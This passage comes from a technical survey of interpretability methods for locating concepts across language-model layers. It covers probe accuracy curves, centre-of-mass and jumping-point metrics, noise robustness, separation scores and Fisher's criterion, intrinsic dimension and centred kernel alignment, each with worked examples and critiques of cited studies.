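| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

On the four truth datasets, the difference of means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. Its advantage was large in the 13B model but often slight in the 70B model. The probes classified these translations about equally well, so their accuracy would not have shown the difference in effect.

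Part of the advantage of the difference of means over logistic regression may come from the size of the intervention rather than its direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it moved its own probe's output from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. For the difference of means, the scaled vector is exactly $\delta$. For a probe at angle $\theta$ to $\delta$, the scaled vector moves the activation only $\cos^2\theta$ as far along $\delta$. That is 80% of the distance in the two-coordinate example, and it would be 25% at 60 degrees.

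The last row of the table is also hard to explain. Directions from likely and unlikely text had large effects in the 13B model, even though they classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the strong correlation between truth and probability in the translations is the cause, but they leave the question open. They also acknowledge that they cannot use simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish truth from what most people believe.

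Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way next-token prediction could produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer toy transformer on data in which true statements occur with true statements and false ones with false ones, so knowing whether the earlier statements are true helps predict later tokens. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps but took much longer to separate true from false linearly.

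### Turning a curve into a layer

Suppose that a probe for a two-class concept has these accuracies in an invented model with eight layers:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The onset is the first layer whose accuracy reaches a chosen threshold. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.6, which puts the onset at layer 0. Raimondi and Gabbrielli use 0.9, which puts it at layer 3. The peak is layer 5. Breadth, the share of layers that reach the threshold, is 8/8 at 0.6 and 5/8 at 0.9.

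The centre of mass is the average layer number, weighted by the accuracy $a_\ell$ at each layer:

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, a_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} a_\ell} = \frac{25.39}{6.74} \approx 3.77$$

A flat curve would give 3.5, so the result barely differs from that for a concept that is equally accessible everywhere. The reason is that even a guessing probe scores 0.5 and so adds weight to every layer. Subtracting 0.5 from each accuracy leaves only the performance above chance:

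$$\frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\,(a_\ell - 0.5)}{\sum_{\ell} (a_\ell - 0.5)} = \frac{11.39}{2.74} \approx 4.16$$

Without subtracting chance accuracy, the centre of mass moves little even when accuracy rises sharply from one layer to the next. Suppose two-class probes on a model with many layers have accuracy 0.5 in the first half of the layers and 1 in the second. The centre of mass is then at a relative depth of only 0.58, and no two-class curve between chance and perfect accuracy can push it beyond about 0.59. Subtracting chance moves it to 0.75, the middle of the half that represents the concept. The adjusted version becomes unstable when accuracy is near chance at every layer, because the denominator is then close to zero.

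Jin and colleagues summarise changes in the curve with ratios. Their jumping point is the first layer at which accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. In the example, this is layer 1. A gradual curve may have no jumping point. If accuracy rises from 0.50 by 0.04 per layer, it reaches 0.90 after ten layers without growing by 10% in any one step.

The converging point is meant to mark where accuracy levels off. The formula gives the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%, which in the example is layer 7, the final layer of the model. The first such layer, layer 5, fits that description better. Readers comparing converging points across papers need to know whether the researchers computed the first such layer or the last.

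### Training one probe on several layers

A separate probe at each layer can miss a concept whose evidence is spread over several layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, therefore gave one probing classifier a weighted average of all the layers:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a)$$

In scalar mixing, training adjusts the numbers $a_\ell$ and the scale $\gamma$ together with the classifier. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) explains that the weights $s_\ell$ can serve as a probability distribution over layers because they come from a softmax. The average layer under this distribution is the centre of gravity, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell$.

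Mixing weights indicate which layers the classifier used in training, which may differ from the layers that help on new text. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) makes this objection, though it also finds that the weights vary smoothly with depth even though the classifier has no information about the order of the layers. The weights are also ambiguous when two neighbouring layers contain nearly the same information, because the classifier can then divide the weight between them in many ways without changing its predictions.

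Tenney and colleagues added a second measure that uses held-out text. They trained a series of classifiers, giving the first only the embedding layer, the next also layer 1, and so on. The gain from layer $\ell$ and the resulting expected layer are

$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{Score}_\ell - \mathrm{Score}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

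The expected layer measures at which layers performance improves, while the centre of mass measures where it is high. If the cumulative scores were 0.62, 0.70, 0.81, 0.90, 0.93, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.94, the centre of mass would be 3.78 but the expected layer would be 2.31, because most of the improvement occurs in the early layers.

Tenney and colleagues applied both measures to eight tasks in BERT-large, which has 24 layers. Parts of speech came earliest, followed in order by constituents (phrases), dependencies (grammatical links between words), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software carried out these tasks one after another in roughly the same order. In BERT-base, which has 12 layers, the tasks came in the same general order and at similar relative depths.

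The two measures gave the same order but different depths. Most of the gains came in layers 1–7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9–20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts based on simple statistics, which suffice for many examples. For parts of speech, the probe already labeled 89% correctly at the embedding. The mixing weights tended to be highest at or just after the last layers that still improved the score. For semantic relations, the weights were close to uniform, so they did not identify a particular layer.

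The order is also an average over many sentences, and individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers at early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the classifiers for semantic roles had identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked, even though semantic roles are usually identified at later layers than entity types.

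Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined these experiments and found no conclusive evidence for such a clean separation by layer. They introduced a probe called GridLoc that accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers. Using it, they found regularities that they considered stronger than those across layers. They concluded that layer depth may be a poor way to explain BERT's linguistic structure. The average layer for a task can correctly summarize a set of probes even if the model has no distinct stage for that task.

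### Layer curves in recent models

Jin and colleagues argue that more complex concepts become accessible at deeper layers, which they call concept depth. They probed nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and used 80% of each dataset for training. They also asked three instruction-tuned models to answer every item directly and took the average accuracy as a measure of difficulty:

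| Dataset | Texts | Accuracy when asked | Shape of the probe curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 2,000 | 0.94 | Rises at intermediate layers |
| Cities (from Marks and Tegmark) | 1,496 | 0.92 | Rises at intermediate layers |
| STSA (film reviews) | 6,920 | 0.91 | Rises at intermediate layers |
| HateEval (hate speech) | 6,000 | 0.76 | Stable from early layers |
| Counterfact (factual claims) | 4,000 | 0.71 | Rises late, to lower accuracy |
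| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 2,290 | 0.70 | Highest in the middle, often below 0.7 |
| Sarcasm (headlines) | 6,000 | 0.66 | Rises at intermediate layers |
| CommonClaim (general claims) | 6,000 | 0.65 | Stable from early layers |
| Coinflip (tracking a coin) | 500 | 0.59 | Highest in the middle |

Jin and colleagues class Counterfact, StrategyQA and Coinflip as complex and the rest as easy. But they define an easy dataset partly as one on which a probe does well at an early or middle layer, so it is less surprising that easy concepts appear early. The models' answers to direct questions are a more independent test of difficulty, and they match this classification less well. CommonClaim and Sarcasm were harder for the models than either Counterfact or StrategyQA, yet both are classed as easy. A probe's accuracy curve can also flatten early because the probe never improves, so early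 convergence doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the concept well.

Larger models in the same family usually reached higher peak accuracy and converged at a smaller relative depth. Coinflip was an exception in the Qwen family, where larger models converged later. The Coinflip test set has only 100 questions, so an accuracy of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. In Gemma-2B, Jin and colleagues also found that putting a meaningless string before each text, or reducing the model's weights to 8 bits, moved convergence to later layers.

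Diera and Scherp collected 1,000 word pairs for each of five kinds of relation, including unrelated pairs. The centre of mass of accuracy across layers lay near the middle of the stack in all three models. However, they did not subtract chance accuracy, and a flat curve would give the same result. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy for synonyms averaged 0.72 over all layers and reached only 0.74 at the best one, so the centre of mass is weak evidence of where synonymy is most accessible. For antonyms, the average was 0.91 and the peak 0.98. The peak layer was highly uncertain for most relations.

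Raimondi and Gabbrielli studied a more abstract concept, the kind of thinking that a question demands. They used Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme with six levels from remembering to creating, and 188 questions per level. With the threshold at 0.9, the onset came at these layers:

| Model | Onset | Number of layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 36 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 32 | 0.13 |
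| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4 | 32 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 11 | 34 | 0.32 |

The wording of the questions may partly explain such early onsets. Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute the probes' accuracy in the first layers, already well above the chance level of 17%, to the words of the questions. The probes mostly confused neighbouring levels, but they also mixed up "apply" and "create", which are three levels apart, probably because both kinds of question are often phrased as commands. Raimondi and Gabbrielli compared all four models at layer 5, although the onset in Gemma came six layers later.

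Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, had even less data, only the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire. They trained probes to identify which of five traits each statement measures. In every model, accuracy rose sharply until a relative depth of about 0.2 and stayed high to the end. They tested the probes on each statement after training on the other 59, but the questionnaire divides its five traits into 15 narrower facets, with an average of four statements each. The training set therefore usually contained about three similar statements from the same facet as the test statement, so holding out whole facets would be a stricter test.

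Small datasets also make the result sensitive to preprocessing. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, probed four models with 215 prompts from 16 categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, and ranked the results in fine detail. Using raw activations instead of standardised ones gave a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the original ordering, and rescaling each activation vector to length 1 gave 0.10. Bouwens therefore reports only broad early, middle and late stages, which is as much precision as about 13 prompts per category can support.

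### When accuracy reaches its ceiling

Accuracy is uninformative when many layers or training stages have nearly the same score. Reblitz-Richardson found this in OLMo-2 1B, an open model whose developers published copies from throughout its training. The task was to distinguish the sentences in 240 pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". After 4,000 training steps, average probe accuracy over the 16 layers was already about 95%, and it hardly changed over the next 32,000 steps.

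Reblitz-Richardson's solution is to add random noise to the test activations and find the amount at which the trained probe fails. For layer $\ell$, the critical noise is

$$\sigma^*_\ell = \min\{\sigma : \mathrm{accuracy}(h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A representation is fragile if a small amount of noise makes the probe fail. The experiments tested noise levels of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and recorded 10 when the probe did not fail at any of them.

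The critical noise, the noise level at which a probe's accuracy falls to 60%, can distinguish layers with equal accuracy. Suppose that every test activation lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary at the same distance $m$. Without noise, accuracy is 100% for any positive $m$. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, accuracy becomes $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it falls to 60% when $\sigma \approx 3.9m$. The critical noise is therefore proportional to $m$, and it continues to rise if training moves the classes further apart after accuracy has reached 100%.

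Critical noise grows with the length of the activations, so comparing it across layers is as misleading as comparing raw distances. In OLMo-2 1B, typical activation values grew about eightfold from early to late layers, and critical noise in raw units was about 7–15 times as high in late layers as in early ones. After Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to each layer's typical activation size, the ratio fell to about 2, and much of the apparent change late in training also disappeared.

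Within one layer, raw noise levels are easier to compare. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned a model separately on moral stories, on bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on text without moral content. The peak probe accuracies were nearly identical, at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.75, but the mean critical noise differed:

| Fine-tuning text | Mean critical noise | Fragile layers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
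| Bare moral statements | 5.63 | 10 |
| Moral stories and non-moral text | 6.94 and 7.38 | 6–7 |

These averages come from a coarse scale on which each noise level is about three times the one before, so a difference of one or two units needs to be confirmed on a finer scale. A harder dataset can also avoid the ceiling. Reblitz-Richardson also built 200 pairs from milder words whose moral meaning depends on context, such as lying to one's parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. Probes for these pairs passed the onset threshold only after 5,000 training steps, compared with 1,000 for the original pairs.

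## Measuring the geometry of activations at every layer

A researcher can compute distances between activations without training a classifier, and unlike probe accuracy, these distances have no maximum value. Some geometric measures describe one labelled concept, while others describe all the activations at a layer and can change sharply even where the representation of the concept of interest does not.

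| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Separation score, Fisher's criterion | One concept at one layer |
| Cosine between concept directions | One concept at two layers, or two concepts at one layer |
| Manifold capacity, few-shot accuracy | A collection of classes at one layer |
| Intrinsic dimension | All recorded activations at one layer |
| Centred kernel alignment | All recorded activations at two layers |

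### The separation score

The separation score is the distance between the two class averages divided by the spread within the classes. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, computes it at layer $\ell$ as

$$S_\ell = \frac{\|\mu^+_\ell - \mu^-_\ell\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^+_\ell + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^-_\ell\right)}}$$

where $\Sigma^+_\ell$ and $\Sigma^-_\ell$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds up the variances of all the dimensions. The division removes the effect of growing norms, because the distance and the spread grow by the same factor.

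However, the score does not measure how well a linear rule can separate the classes. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the class averages lie 2 apart along the first. Both classes are normally distributed with the same variances and are equally common. The best linear rule then puts its boundary halfway between the averages, and its accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation along the first dimension. Three layers can have the same score and very different accuracies:

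| Layer | Variance along the concept axis | Variance along the other axis | Separation score | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 84% |
| B | 0.04 | 1.96 | 1.41 | almost 100% |
| C | 1.96 | 0.04 | 1.41 | 76% |

The variances add up to 2 at every layer, so the score is always $2/\sqrt{2}$. But only the variance along the concept axis makes the classes overlap. Adding a third dimension with a variance of 100 and no relation to the concept would lower layer A's score to 0.20 and leave its accuracy at 84%. Work on dominant dimensions and massive activations showed that real models have dimensions like this, so a dip in a separation curve may have nothing to do with the concept.

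In this example, standardising each dimension first puts the layers in the right order, with scores of 1.15 for layer A, 1.92 for B and 0.90 for C. It helps less when the unrelated variation runs diagonally across many dimensions, because standardising only rescales each coordinate separately.

Henry acknowledges that two layers with equal scores can differ in how separable the classes are, and adds a second measure, coherence, which is the share of the total variance, with both classes pooled, that lies along the direction of greatest variance. Coherence doesn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't depend on which direction that is. It is 0.67 at layer A and 0.65 at layer B, although the direction of greatest variance is the concept axis at A and the other axis at B.

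### Fisher's criterion

Fisher's criterion corrects the score by counting only the variance along the direction that separates the classes. For a direction $w$ and the difference of means $\delta$, it is

$$J(w) = \frac{(w^\top \delta)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}, \qquad \max_w J(w) = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of the two class covariance matrices. The maximum lies at $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the direction of linear discriminant analysis. It is 4 at layer A, 100 at layer B and about 2 at layer C. Under the assumptions of the example, the best linear accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt{J}/2)$, so the criterion always ranks the layers correctly.

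As with the corrected difference-of-means probe, $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. With 4,096 dimensions, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but 500 texts in two classes show within-class variation in at most 498 directions. In the remaining directions the estimated variance is zero, so any difference between the class averages there makes the criterion infinite, even if the labels are random.

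The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a covariance matrix that has equal variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma}{d}\, I$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the criterion becomes $d\,S^2$, the squared separation score multiplied by a constant. The separation score is therefore equivalent to Fisher's criterion when the researcher estimates only the total size of the noise, not its direction. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the result depends on how much shrinkage the researcher chose.

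It takes less computation to fix $w$ on the training texts, project held-out texts onto it and compute the ratio along that line, because this requires one variance instead of millions of entries. With the difference of means as $w$, the ratio is correct for all three layers above. The ratio leaves out only what a probe could gain by subtracting correlated noise, which was the difference between 76% and 79% in the earlier example of truth and formality.

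Linear discriminant analysis usually improves only slightly on the difference of means, but the gain can be large. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) compared the two methods for 17 concepts in six models, always at the same layer and on held-out texts. AUROC averaged 0.965 for the difference of means and 0.997 for linear discriminant analysis. The gain was 0.002 in the 54 of 102 cases where the difference of means already reached 0.99, and 0.117 in the 22 cases where it fell below 0.95. Those 22 cases mostly involved deception, causation, authorisation and the severity of threats. For such concepts, a separation curve may stay low at layers where a better direction separates the classes well.

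### How a concept's direction turns

The separation score uses only the length of the difference of means. Its direction can also change from layer to layer. Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, the difference of means follows the same rule:

$$\delta_\ell = \delta_{\ell-1} + \delta^{\mathrm{block}}_\ell$$

The last term is the difference between the average block outputs for the two classes. Researchers measure the change of direction by the cosine of the angle between two layers' directions:

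$$\cos(\delta_\ell, \delta_m) = \frac{\delta_\ell^\top \delta_m}{\|\delta_\ell\|\,\|\delta_m\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. Suppose that the difference of means is $\delta_{\ell-1} = (1, 0)$ and that the next block adds $(0, 2)$ to it. The new difference is $(1, 2)$, and its cosine with the old one is 0.45. The class means still differ by 1 along the first axis, so if the block adds no noise there, a probe trained at the earlier layer works exactly as well at the later one. A low cosine shows that the model has added a difference in another direction, but the old representation may still be present.

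Cosines between neighbouring layers are also a poor measure of the total change. If the direction turns by 10 degrees at each of eight layers, every neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.98. When all the turns are in the same plane, they add up to 80 degrees and the cosine between the first and last directions is 0.17. When each turn is at right angles to all earlier ones, that cosine is 0.88. Researchers therefore need to compare distant layers directly.

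Henry did this for 17 concepts in 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters, mostly using 250 contrast pairs per concept and the activation at the final token. This work and its companion on allocation zones are unreviewed preprints by one independent author. In their second versions, from August 2026, Henry withdrew several claims made in the first.

The method first divides the model into segments at the dips of the separation curve, so that each segment contains one peak. It counts peaks as low as 0.5% of the highest score, and merges neighbouring segments if the dip between them is shallower than 3% of that score. Henry calls the segments concept allocation zones. They are defined only by the shape of the curve, although the name suggests a place where the model builds the concept.

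Each concept had an average of 2.21 segments per model. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, the curve for Henry's credibility concept peaked at layers 9 and 45, while the curve for causation formed a single segment covering the whole network. Where a concept had two peaks, the average cosine between the directions at those peaks was 0.12–0.41, depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 expected for random directions. Henry compared both directions with the embeddings of related words to test whether the early peak reflects individual words and the late one reflects meaning in context. The cosines were about 0.02 at both peaks, which did not support this explanation.

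In the main result, the absolute cosine between the direction at a segment's first layer and the direction at its last averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Part of any such change comes from estimating each direction from a limited number of texts. To measure this noise, Henry estimated the same layer's direction twice in seven models, each time from half of the pairs. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970.

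This noise floor comes from the layer where separation is highest, and the direction at the start of a segment is probably noisier. How much noisier would it have to be to explain the whole result? If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the cosines between independent estimates at the first and last layers, then approximately

$$\text{measured cosine} = \text{true cosine} \times \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

If the direction did not really change and $r_2 = 0.970$, a measured cosine of 0.285 would require $r_1$ to be about 0.08. Early directions do seem noisier, but not by that much. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeatedly resampled 32 training pairs for each of six moral concepts and retrained the probes on OLMo-2 1B. The resampled directions had average cosines with the original of 0.74–0.80 in layers 0–5 and generally above 0.80 in later layers. The probes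 and model were different from Henry's, but these results make it unlikely that noise explains most of Henry's result.

The exact figure of 0.285 is less certain. It depends on how finely the method divides the curve, because the direction can turn more over a longer segment. The average rises to 0.342 when every segment has equal weight, instead of every combination of concept and model. Estimates of the direction are also noisier in some models. In Gemma-2-2B, two estimates of the same layer's direction had a cosine of only 0.760.

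Taking the absolute value of the cosine also hides reversals. Because the labels are the same at both layers, a reversal means that the classes have swapped sides along that line, and a probe trained at one layer would get nearly every answer wrong at the other. The sign is therefore more than the labelling convention Henry argues it is, and the signed cosine is worth reporting too.

Henry then tested whether a direction works better after it has settled. One probe took the direction from a segment's last layer and applied it at the next layer, or at the same layer if the model ended there. The other used the direction at the segment's peak layer. Henry removed each direction from the activations and measured how much separation between the classes remained at the model's last layer. The settled-layer probe removed more of the separation than the peak-layer probe in 341 of 493 cases (69%).

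But the settled layer is usually deeper, and a later intervention leaves the model fewer blocks in which to rebuild the concept. The settled-layer probe did better than control layers at a similar depth in only 263 cases, or 53%, close to chance. Depth therefore explains the advantage at least as well as settling does. An earlier control favoured settling in 361 of 382 cases, but Henry had compared interventions at an average of 2.57 layers with an intervention at one layer. Most of the advantage disappeared once both sides used the same number of layers.

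The first version of Henry's allocation-zone paper also made a claim, since withdrawn, that seven concepts appear in a similar order in different models. It reported a median rank correlation of 0.473 between each model's order and the average order, but a new calculation gave 0.05. The correlation rose to 0.43 when Henry used the same activations and curves but defined a concept's main layer by its tallest peak instead of its highest-scoring segment, so the evidence for a common order depends on the definition.

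### The dimension of a whole layer

Intrinsic dimension describes the cloud of activations as a whole. A layer may have 4,096 coordinates while its activations lie close to a surface that needs only 15 numbers to specify a position. Researchers can estimate this number without labels, from the distances between neighbouring points. In a cloud of intrinsic dimension $D$, the number of points within a small distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^D$. If $r_k$ is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, then

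$$D \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

If the 32nd neighbour is 32% farther away than the 16th, the dimension is about 2.5. If it is only 5% farther away, the dimension is about 14.

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used a statistical version of this estimate, also with the 16th and 32nd neighbours. They recorded activations at the last token of 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In Llama 3 8B, the intrinsic dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to a peak of 14 around layer 16. The peak was 16.5 when the prompt contained five solved examples, and 21 after the researchers fine-tuned the model on such questions. In each case, the dimension fell sharply over the next three layers.

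To see what the activations represented before and after this change, the researchers looked for clusters of nearby points. They scored how well the clusters matched the subjects, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. With five examples in the prompt, the score reached 0.82 around layer 3. In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4, more than 80% of the points shared a single subject. In later layers, especially after fine-tuning, the clusters corresponded more closely to the answer letters.

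The subjects were therefore most visible more than ten layers before the intrinsic dimension peaked. Doimo and colleagues also cite one earlier result that links abstract meaning to layers where the representation is compressed, while another links layers of high dimension to the shift from surface features to syntax and meaning. A peak in intrinsic dimension can mark a general change in how the model processes the text, but it does not identify the layer at which the model represents a particular concept. The peak was also less pronounced in the Llama 2 models and absent in the 7-billion-parameter version.

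A concept could go from overlapping classes to perfect linear separation with little or no change in intrinsic dimension, when that dimension is estimated from distances between nearest neighbours. If two classes form separate clouds, almost every point's nearest neighbours belong to its own class. Moving the clouds further apart makes the classes easier to separate but leaves the distances to those neighbours unchanged.

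### Many classes and few examples

Some measures describe a large collection of classes, a scope between one concept and the whole layer. They treat each class as a cloud of activations, known in this literature as a manifold. Manifold capacity is the number of classes per dimension of the space at which a linear rule can still separate the two groups in about half of all random divisions of the classes.

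Two extreme cases show how the size and shape of the clouds affect it. If every class is a single point, the capacity is 2, so a space of 4,096 dimensions can hold 8,192 classes in this sense. If instead every class extends without limit in $D$ directions of its own, a separating rule has to ignore all those directions. With $P$ classes in $N$ dimensions, this leaves $N - PD$ dimensions in which to separate $P$ points:

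$$P = 2(N - PD), \qquad \frac{P}{N} = \frac{2}{1 + 2D}$$

For $D = 10$ and $N = 4{,}096$, the number of classes falls from 8,192 to 390. Real classes lie between these extremes. A rise in capacity at a layer means the layer has made the classes in general more compact or better arranged, but the classes a researcher is interested in may be exceptions.

Few-shot geometry concerns how well someone could learn to distinguish two classes using a handful of examples. Sorscher and colleagues published a theory of it in 2022, and researchers had used the theory for vision before Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024) applied it to the layers of LLaMA-3-8B in *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*. They report that the geometric properties vary across layers in ways specific to language models. They also checked that the theory applies to a text-embedding model from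 OpenAI.

A simple case shows why few-shot accuracy differs from separation. The researcher averages $m$ examples of each class and assigns a new text to the nearer average. Suppose that both classes vary equally in $D$ dimensions and not at all in the others. If their separation score is $S$, accuracy is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{S^2\sqrt{D}}{2\sqrt{S^2(1+1/m) + 2/m + 1/m^2}}\right)$$

With a separation score of 1 and one example per class, accuracy is about 87% when $D = 25$ and 99% when $D = 100$. The same total variation causes fewer errors when it is spread over more dimensions, because less of it falls along any one line. A researcher may therefore need more examples at one layer than at another with the same separation score. With unlimited examples, accuracy at $D = 25$ would also exceed 99%.

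### Similarity between layers

Instead of describing each layer separately, a researcher can measure how similar two layers are. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common way to do this. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the same texts at two layers, one text per row, after subtracting the average from each column. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

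where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the texts in the same way, even if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. A probe trained at one layer could fail completely at the other and CKA would still be 1.

Henry notes that CKA gives one score for the whole space and does not identify the features that two layers share. It can also miss the loss of a concept. Suppose a layer varies along only two uncorrelated directions, and the concept has a tenth of the variance of the other, unrelated direction. If the next layer removes the concept entirely, CKA falls only to

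$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.995$$

Representational similarity analysis can focus on chosen concepts instead. At each layer, the researcher computes a matrix of the cosines between all pairs of concept directions. Two layers are similar if their matrices are similar.

According to Henry's account of Anthropic's 2026 study of emotion concepts, the researchers recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on stories about each of 171 emotions. They computed a vector for each emotion by averaging its activations and subtracting the average over all emotions. Emotions with similar meanings had similar vectors. The main axes were valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited, as in human psychology. These relations were stable across layers, particularly from the early-middle to the late layers.

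A stable arrangement is compatible with the turning directions in Henry's work. If a layer rotates all the emotion vectors together, every vector changes direction but the angles between them stay the same. In symbols, with a rotation matrix $Q$,

$$(Qu)^\top(Qv) = u^\top Q^\top Q\,v = u^\top v$$

The study gives evidence that the relations between emotions persist over many layers. It does not show that a probe for joy would transfer between those layers, or that any one of them is the best place to read joy. Averaging over many stories also removes most of the variation between texts, so the average vectors for joy and grief could have a clear and stable relation at a layer where the activations for individual stories about them overlap considerably.

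The cosines between concepts also depend on what the researcher subtracts. In OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six kinds of moral content, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating, each against its own matched neutral sentences. The average cosine between the six directions stayed between 0.216 and 0.274 at all 16 layers, which suggests that they share a small moral component. Six unrelated concepts, including tense and topic, provided two controls at layer 7:

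| Concepts and comparison texts | Average cosine at layer 7 |
|---|---|
| Non-moral concepts, each with its own neutral texts | 0.013 |
| Moral concepts, each with its own neutral texts | 0.24 |
| Non-moral concepts, all with the same neutral texts | 0.53 |

The last row mostly results from the shared comparison texts. If the concept averages $\mu_i$ and the neutral average $\mu_0$ all have the same length and are orthogonal to one another, any two directions $\mu_i - \mu_0$ have a cosine of exactly 0.5 because both contain $-\mu_0$. Subtracting the overall average instead, as in the emotion study, avoids this particular problem.

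The average cosine can be stable across layers even when the relations between individual concepts change. Reblitz-Richardson also grouped the six moral concepts by similarity at each layer. The most consistent pairing, care with sanctity, appeared at only 10 of the 16 layers. Shared emotional tone might account for some of the moral component, but the study did not test this.

### When a concept follows a curve

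The measures that use a concept direction assume that one line summarizes well how the concept changes the activations. This assumption can fail for concepts with many values, such as a quantity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, the activations formed a smooth curve.

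Linear probes could still identify each value along the curve. When they chose between the nine means, their accuracy was 0.87 at layer 0 and 0.99 at layer 15. But a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means, 300 and 350, worked only on nearby pairs, and its accuracy fell for pairs further away.

A half circle shows why. Let a quantity grow from 0 to 4 while the activation moves along the half circle in equal steps, and let a researcher take the direction from the activation for 0 to the one for 2:

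| Quantity | Activation | Projection onto the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | −0.71 |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
| 3 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | 0.71 |

The projection rises at first and then falls, so the quantities 2 and 4 have the same projection. The direction also differs between small and large quantities. Within the same layer, the step from 0 to 1 has a cosine of −0.71 with the step from 3 to 4, although both increase the quantity by one. If a researcher used texts with small values at one layer and texts with large values at another, the concept's direction would seem to change between layers even if it hadn't. Comparisons of directions across layers should therefore use the same texts at every layer.

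Moving an activation in a straight line also takes it off the curve. The midpoint between the activations for 0 and 4 is (0, 0), which is far from the activation for any quantity. Sarfati and colleagues observed a similar effect in Llama 3.2. They moved activations for a mean of 300 along the difference of means towards those for 700. When the model's predictions averaged 500, their spread was much wider than it should have been. Moving the activations along the curve instead changed the mean while keeping the spread closer to its original value.

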